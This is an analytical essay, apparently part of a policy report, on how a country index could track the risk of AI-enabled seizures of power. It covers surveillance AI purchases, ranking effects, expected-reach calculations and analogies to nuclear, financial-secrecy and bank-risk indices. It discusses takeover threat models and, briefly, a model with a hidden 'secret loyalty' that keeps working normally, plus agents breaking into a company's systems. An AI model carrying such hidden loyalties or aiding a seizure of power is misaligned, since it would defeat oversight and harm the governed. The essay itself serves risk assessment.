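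The most relevant finding is that weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, and their purchases had not been rising beforehand. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did sales of other advanced technology. Purchases during unrest also coincided with a decline in political institutions. The purchases may not have caused the decline, because a frightened ruler might both buy cameras and weaken the courts. Even then, the purchases would be a useful warning sign that a country index could include.

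A March 2026 report by Britain's Institute of Development Studies found that eleven African countries had together spent more than $2 billion on systems that recognise faces and track cars, including over $470 million by Nigeria (Semafor, *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech*, 2026). Chinese companies supplied all eleven, and governments often used the systems against political opponents and human rights activists, according to the South China Morning Post. The countries are Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe (Biometric Update, *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*).

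None of the nine African countries with a coup between 2020 and 2025 is on that list. The IDS researchers studied only a selection of countries, so this doesn't prove that surveillance prevents coups. But it suggests that an assessor who looked for AI-related danger only in countries with recent coups would miss many of the governments buying the technology.

### Watching opponents and replacing soldiers

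There is a good argument that these purchases are not the beginning of AI-enabled coups. Surveillance helps a ruler find opponents, but police officers still have to arrest them and judges or jailers have to keep them locked up, and any of these people can refuse. A system that can replace them would have to make decisions and use force, which a face recognition camera can't do.

The cameras often disappoint their buyers, too. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed level or rose over the next few years. People Feldstein consulted in the Philippines called their government's Chinese system mostly "security theater". He also quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who found almost no rigorous evidence about the effects of Chinese surveillance technology outside China. These judgements date from 2022, before language models could search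 the recordings for suspicious behaviour, so they may be too reassuring now.

The distinction between watching people and replacing them is also less clear than the reply suggests. A dictator's helpers include secret policemen and informers, and AI can take over much of their work. *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), an opinion article in Global Voices, argues that African governments increasingly buy software on credit to do what once required informers and secret police. Good surveillance could also make the remaining helpers more obedient. A colonel who thinks the president's AI reads every message is less likely to ask other colonels whether they will refuse an order.

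The reply is therefore right about soldiers but only partly right about officials. For now, cheap AI helps people keep power more than it helps them take it. It could still greatly help an elected leader who is slowly removing checks on their power, because for such a leader keeping power and seizing it are almost the same thing.

Another objection is that defenders can download the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic who thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

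A court or an opposition party is more like the hospital than like Hugging Face, because it has few engineers and probably runs old software. In a self-coup, its opponent would also control the police and the electricity supply, and could confiscate its computers. Equal access to models would help more against a small group of officers, since the government would usually have more money and chips than they did. A country index could usefully include whether courts, election officials and legislators have competent technical staff of their own.

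### Many local seizures or one global one

Cheap AI and frontier AI create different risks. Cheap AI could contribute to many local seizures of power, each confined to one country. Whether it does depends on who the local police obey and whether a court can stop the government from spying on its opponents. These facts differ from country to country, so assessors should evaluate every country separately, with extra attention to the "swing states", where checks on power still exist but could be lost. They should also record who maintains each country's surveillance systems and what those people are allowed to do.

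A seizure with global reach would need AI much better than anyone else's, and enough chips to run it at a huge scale. A six-month-old open-weight model can't provide this. If AI progress speeds up as Cotra expects, people with open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier in capability, even if the lag in months stayed the same. The United States, China and the leading companies are the right units for this risk. The eleven African coups are very weak evidence about it.

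A government with frontier AI could help friendly officers take power in one country after another, in exchange for minerals and votes at the United Nations. Each seizure would be local, and a country index would record them as separate events, but together they would give the foreign backer influence over many millions of people. To notice this, an assessor would have to check whether the same foreign advisers, models or data centres appeared in several cases.

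## Whether a world ranking misdirects attention

Most people who hear about a country index never look at the indicators behind it. They see the ranking and perhaps a headline about the lowest-ranked countries. An index could therefore be right about every country's own institutions and still lead journalists, donors and governments to neglect a state from which a power seizure could spread.

### How ratings change what governments do

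The United States has rated other governments' efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. Tier 1 is the best rating and Tier 3 the worst. In 2004 the State Department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Early editions left out countries the department had too little information about, so researchers could compare rated countries with unrated ones.

In *Politics by Number*, the political scientists Kelley and Simmons tracked when each country made all forms of trafficking a crime, from 2000 to 2011. Using a Cox model, they estimated that among countries without such a law, rated countries were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as unrated ones to pass one in a given year. The estimate accounts for other influences, such as civil liberties, the number of countries in the region that already had a law, and whether the country had ratified the United Nations treaty on trafficking.

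The size of the effect depended on the rating.

| Rating | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with an unrated country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6–3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7–1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6–4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2–8.2 times |

Kelley and Simmons accept that their statistics can't prove the ratings caused the laws, but they looked for signs that the State Department gave bad ratings to countries that were about to act anyway, and found almost none. Countries with bad ratings tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them slower to act. Fear of losing American aid doesn't explain the result either. From 2004, a country could lose aid over a bad rating, but this rarely happened, and rated countries that received no aid were also more likely to pass a law.

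### Whether attention goes to the bottom

The worst-rated countries responded most. The middle group, Tier 2, responded least, and its figure is low enough that chance could explain it. A very good or very bad rating also made major news stories about trafficking more likely to name a country.

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports an experiment that gives more direct evidence about bad ranks. The researchers showed 150 American investment professionals India's figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income, but described the country only as an emerging economy. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th on the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the investors who saw the rank of 130 were about one point less willing to recommend investing than those who saw none.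 The difference fell to 0.6 points, and became less certain, once the researchers adjusted for the investors' experience and strategy. A rank of 30 made no clear difference compared with no rank.

A bad rank deterred investors, but a good one had little effect. No group saw a middle rank, so the experiment can't confirm that the middle of a table gets the least attention.

Rankings can also redirect the work of officials. By 2015, more than fifty governments had committees that used the World Bank's data to plan reforms. The effects on regulation were modest. After the World Bank began publishing a full ranking in 2006, the cost of starting a business fell about 5% below its earlier trend, and the number of procedures fell about 2% below. The time required and the minimum capital did not clearly depart from their earlier trends.

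China would probably be at or near the bottom of an AI ranking, as it is in CORDA, and would get the headlines. The United States would probably be in the middle or upper part, as it is in V-Dem's democracy ranking and Ward and Beger's coup forecast. If governments responded to an AI index as they did to the trafficking report, an American government in the middle of the table would feel the least pressure.

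An American government near the top of the ranking might feel somewhat more pressure. Tier 1 countries passed laws more often than unrated ones, and Kelley and Simmons suggest that they wanted to keep their status. But a government defending a high rank would focus on whatever the index measured. If that was mainly elections and press freedom, the ranking would give it no reason to change who can give instructions to the army's AI.

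Pressure on China might not achieve much, because countries with worse civil liberties were slower to pass trafficking laws. The publisher's reputation matters too. A superpower published the trafficking report and the World Bank published the business index, whereas four researchers produced CORDA. For now, governments are more likely to ignore an index of AI risk than to be misled by it.

These studies also don't show that attention to the worst-rated countries reduced attention to others. A journalist who reports on the risk of a coup in Chad might otherwise have written about something unrelated to AI. Misdirection is a bigger problem when a resource is fixed, such as the time of the few inspectors who understand both AI and military command.

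### How reach can reverse the order

In an invented example, Country A has 50 million people and a 20% chance of a power seizure over some period. Country B leads the world in AI, has 340 million people and has a 2% chance. A ranking by likelihood puts A far above B.

An assessor could instead rank them by expected reach, which is the likelihood of a seizure multiplied by the number of people who would come under the new rulers' control. If each seizure stays within one country, A still comes first, with 20% × 50 million = 10 million. B has 2% × 340 million = 6.8 million.

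Now suppose that a ruler who had seized B might use its AI to take control of the other 7.66 billion people in the world. If *p* is the likelihood of a seizure in B and *s* is the chance that it then extends to everyone else, B's expected reach is

*p* × (340 million + *s* × 7,660 million).

When *s* is 10%, this comes to 2% × 1,106 million, or about 22 million, which is more than twice A's figure. The two countries tie when *s* is about 2.1%, because the bracket then equals 500 million.

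| Chance that a seizure in B extends to the rest of the world | B's expected reach | Country ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8 million | A |
| 1% | 8.3 million | A |
| 2.1% | 10 million | Tie |
| 10% | 22 million | B |
| 50% | 83 million | B |

The order therefore depends on *s*, which no country index measures. *s* depends on how far B's AI is ahead, how quickly AI improves, and whether other countries could defend themselves or withhold chips, so facts about B alone can't determine it. Someone who expects gradual AI progress might put *s* at one in a thousand, while someone who finds Forethought's scenario of a decisive lead plausible might put it at one in three. They could agree on every fact about A's and B's courts and still rank the countries in opposite orders.

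An error in *p* could also change the order. With no spread beyond B's borders, B would overtake A if its *p* were 3% instead of 2%. No coup forecast is accurate enough to rule out an error of that size. But forecasters can compare estimates of *p* with past coups, which they can't do for *s*.

The example also shows how much it could matter where prevention efforts go. With *s* at 10%, reducing the likelihood of a seizure in B by one percentage point would lower expected reach by about 11 million, while eliminating all the risk in A would lower it by only 10 million. This favors concentrating on B, unless outsiders cannot influence what happens there. A foreign aid agency, for example, may be able to help A's courts but have no way to affect who commands B's military AI.

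Expected reach is a crude measure. It counts a citizen who loses a working democracy the same as one who exchanges one dictator for another, and it ignores how long the new ruler stays. An index could make disagreement about *s* visible, instead of hiding it in the weights, by publishing each country's population and likelihood of a power seizure and letting readers enter their own value of *s*.

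### Separate rankings for countries that hold dangerous material

Other fields have assessed risks concentrated in a few countries or companies that are not necessarily the weakest. One solution is to avoid putting every country in the same table.

The Nuclear Security Index covers 175 countries and Taiwan. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment*, the 2026 edition has three rankings:

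- One ranks the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material by how well they protect it from theft.
- One ranks the other 154 countries and areas by how much they support international efforts, because thieves could use them as hiding places or transit routes.
- One ranks 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities by how well they protect those facilities from sabotage.

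For the 22 holders, the index considers how much material they have and at how many sites, their security measures (including precautions against insiders), their international commitments, their domestic laws, and wider conditions such as corruption and armed conflict. The ranking of the 154 leaves out the quantity of material and the measures that protect it. Because the index ranks the two groups separately, Nigeria can't push a country with tonnes of plutonium down into the middle of the table, where it would go unnoticed.

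An AI version would separately rank states where somebody could seize a frontier model, perhaps using the twelve-month rule for AI-leading states. This ranking would score the developers' security and the control of military AI. Another ranking could cover states that host large data centres but have no frontier developer. Its data would be mainly chip numbers and operators, which outsiders can partly estimate. Data for the leading states would have to come from companies and armed forces.

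The analogy with the nuclear index is weakest for countries without a frontier developer. A shorter set of questions makes sense for a country with no plutonium to steal, but a country without a frontier developer can still suffer a seizure carried out with imported or open-weight AI, and would need as many questions about its own institutions as any other. Plutonium will also be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, while a frontier model may be ordinary within a year. Finally, the nuclear index treats the government as the guard, but in a self-coup the AI needs protection from the head of government.

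### Combining vulnerability with scale

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, ranks 141 countries and territories in one table by how much they help people hide money from other countries' authorities, but it adjusts for their size. Its *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) criticises lists of tax havens for concentrating on places with a tiny share of global finance, often remote islands.

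Each country gets a secrecy score, *S*, from 0 to 100, based on more than a hundred questions about its laws. It also gets a scale weight, *W*, which is its share of the world's exports of financial services. The index value is

*S*³ × *W*^(1/3).

The network rejected multiplying the secrecy score *S* by the size weight *W*, because a few countries provide so much of the world's cross-border finance that the ranking would have been little more than a list of the largest financial centres. It instead cubes the score and takes the cube root of the weight, so that secretive laws influence the ranking more and size influences it less. The network calls this choice subjective.

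The resulting ranking places large economies alongside small islands. The United States came first again in 2025, according to Corruption Watch's *Tax Justice Network financial secrecy a growing driver of autocracy*. The British Virgin Islands ranked 16th with a secrecy score of 72, and Britain ranked 20th with a score of 45 (BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025)). Cubing the scores makes the islands' count about four times as much as Britain's, but Britain almost makes up for this with its much larger share of the financial business.

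An AI version could combine a country's vulnerability to a seizure with its share of the AI on which other countries depend. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for that share, but it shows roughly how the formula would behave. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, 720 times the share of a country with 0.1%, but taking the cube root reduces that ratio to about nine. Because the vulnerability score is cubed, the small country would still rank above the United States if its score were a little more than twice as high, say 75 against 35. If the index simply multiplied score by share, the small country could never rank above the United States. Whether fragile states or AI powers dominated the top of the index would therefore depend on the exponents, and no evidence could show which exponents were right.

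The expected reach calculation doesn't have this problem, because a probability multiplied by a number of people has a clear meaning. But vulnerability scores are not probabilities, so multiplying them by population would only look more rigorous.

Another difficulty is that no international body records which governments use which country's AI. The Tax Justice Network, by contrast, takes most of the weights in its *Financial Secrecy Index* from IMF statistics and, according to the index's update log, revises them every year. Even in finance, estimates can be badly wrong. The Cayman Islands' weight fell sharply in the 2022 edition, when figures for its actual exports of financial services became available.

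The harm from financial secrecy also probably grows roughly in proportion to the money passing through. The power that AI gives a state over its rivals might not grow as steadily. A state with slightly better AI may have no power over them until its lead is large enough to disarm them.

One detail of the method would work well in an AI index. The network also tries to score Britain together with its overseas territories and crown dependencies, whose laws need London's approval. It adds up their scale weights and, in the option closest to its general approach, gives the group the worst score any member has on each indicator. An AI index could score the United States together with the foreign data centres that American companies run in the same way. A weakness at a site in Brazil or Abu Dhabi would then count against the state that can give its operator orders.

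### Compulsory reviews of a few countries

The International Monetary Fund selects the countries whose financial troubles could do the most damage to others and reviews each one in detail, without ranking their financial systems. Before 2010 these reviews were voluntary, and the United States, where the 2008 crisis began, had not completed one. The Fund then made them compulsory for 25 countries and territories with systemically important financial sectors.

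Under a method adopted in 2021, the list has 47 members. The Fund reviews 32 of them every five years and 15 every ten. It chooses them mainly by the size of their financial sectors and their links to other countries, so good management doesn't exempt a system from review. The reviewers assess the banks' health, test how they would cope with a severe shock, and examine whether regulators have the powers and plans to handle a crisis.

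An AI version would select states by how far the effects of a power seizure there could reach. This would need only rough data on models, compute and foreign customers, most of which Epoch AI and others already estimate. Reviewers would then examine who has access to unreleased models and who controls military AI. They would run an exercise involving an unlawful order in place of the banks' stress test. They would need secret information, and they would report problems to fix rather than rank the states.

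Five years is much too long for AI. A review completed in late 2021 would have predated ChatGPT by a year. The Fund's members also accept its supervision under a treaty, but no such treaty exists for AI, so the United States and China could refuse to be reviewed. A finance minister usually wants to know whether the banks are about to fail, but a president planning a self-coup would want the reviewers to find nothing, so even if both governments agreed to a review, they might not cooperate honestly.

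### Scoring companies by how much depends on them

Bank regulators also score individual companies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together central banks and regulators, designed the method behind the Financial Stability Board's yearly list of banks. It has five categories with equal weight:

- size
- connections with other financial companies
- how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services
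- complexity
- cross-border activity, measured by what the bank is owed by and owes to people and companies in other countries

A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 2% of the total in every category would score 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list and must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, depending on its score.

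An equivalent score for AI companies could measure compute, links with cloud companies and other suppliers, and how long customers would need to switch to a competitor. Complexity might mean the number of separate systems in which a model can act without human approval. Cross-border activity would be the number of people living under foreign governments whose police, armies or payment systems run on the company's model. Such a score would identify a single supplier whose corruption could bring down thirty countries at once. Calculating it would require customer lists and contracts, which companies rarely publish, so regulators would have to demand them.

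The Basel score is designed to leave out how likely a bank is to fail, and an AI version would also leave out *q*, the chance of a secret loyalty. That is acceptable for choosing which companies to inspect, but readers shouldn't treat the score as an inspection result.

Two differences from banking are more serious. When a bank fails, its customers know within days, whereas a corrupted model would keep working normally. Extra capital also absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, but governments have nothing similar to protect them against a disloyal army. Using shares is also a problem, because if every AI company doubled its power over foreign governments in a year, all their scores would stay the same.

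None of the four designs would detect a president and an AI company acting together. The nuclear index comes closest because it includes questions about insiders, but those questions are meant for governments that want to stop them.

### The defence of ranking everyone

The history of the Financial Secrecy Index is also the best argument for a complete ranking. In 2009 the Tax Justice Network chose its first sixty countries and territories by taking any that appeared on at least two of eleven lists compiled by international bodies and academics. Two years later it checked whether it had covered the world's twenty largest exporters of financial services, and had to add nine of them. The experts had missed these nine because they were looking for places that resembled their idea of a tax haven.

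A short list for AI could fail in the same way. An expert who based one on the 2023 census of cloud regions would have had no reason to include the United Arab Emirates, but two years later the country was planning Stargate UAE. An annual screen of every country would have detected this change.

A good reply is that experts also choose the indicators in a full ranking, so their blind spots affect every country in it. CORDA could avoid overlooking any country by scoring them all, and still miss AI systems that replace officials and answer only to the leader. Kim and colleagues cite the OECD's handbook on such indices, which warns that a badly built one can obscure failures and invite simplistic conclusions.

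A full ranking also serves people whom a list of AI powers would ignore. Someone in Zambia may care more about whether Zambia's police are buying surveillance AI than about the expected global reach of a power seizure. The nuclear index uses separate tables but still offers something to every country, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026) promises specific steps for all 176 countries and areas. A low national score would be useful to a Zambian legislator even if it didn't matter for world security.

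### A broad screen followed by detailed reviews

An assessor could use public data to screen every country quickly, then review a smaller number in detail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that screening a country takes one person one week and a detailed review takes ten people ten weeks, or 100 person-weeks.

| Approach | Countries screened | Countries reviewed in detail | Cost in person-weeks |
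|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Short list only | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| Screen, then reviews | 190 | 10 | 1,190 |
| Detailed review of every country | 0 | 190 | 19,000 |

The combined approach takes about six times as much work as either of the two least demanding ones, but only about 6% as much as reviewing every country. Screening is a small part of that work, so leaving out the countries that seem least worrying would save very little. One week is a realistic assumption only because V-Dem and others already collect most of the political data.

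A screen can be useful even if its predictions are weak. The task force's forecast ranked Thailand fourth before the country's army took power in 2014. That ranking could not have justified sanctions or an evacuation, but it would have put Thailand on a list of ten countries to examine. When Predictive Heuristics tested coup forecasts on the 2010s, nearly one in twenty flagged country-years had a coup attempt. If an AI screen did as well, ten reviews a year would include a country with an attempt about once every two years, compared with about once every eight years if the ten countries were picked at random. Most reviews would still find no plot, though they might well find weaknesses to repair.

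If a high score only prompts a review, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary review. A false alarm in a published world ranking can scare off investors, as the experiment with the rank of 130 suggests.

Likelihood shouldn't be the only criterion for the list of ten. States that lead in AI should get a detailed review whatever their score, as countries with large financial sectors do at the IMF. In the example of A and B, the assessor would then examine both without needing to know whether *s* was 1% or 10%. The most important AI companies, selected by a score like the Basel Committee's, would need their own reviews, and so would their dealings with heads of government.

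It would also make sense to pick one or two of the ten at random from the countries that the screen rates as safe. Tax authorities likewise audit some people at random, because they can't otherwise learn what their usual warning signs miss. If a random review found that a well-governed country had given its prime minister sole control of an automated police force, the assessor would know that the screen lacked an indicator and could add one for all 190 countries.

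The assessor could publish the screen's results in bands, with the AI-leading states in a separate list, as in the nuclear index. Kelley and Simmons found large differences between a few broad categories, so a government may respond to a warning without being told its exact rank. A journalist looking for the worst country could still find the bottom band, but the states from which a seizure might spread would no longer be hidden in the middle of the same table.
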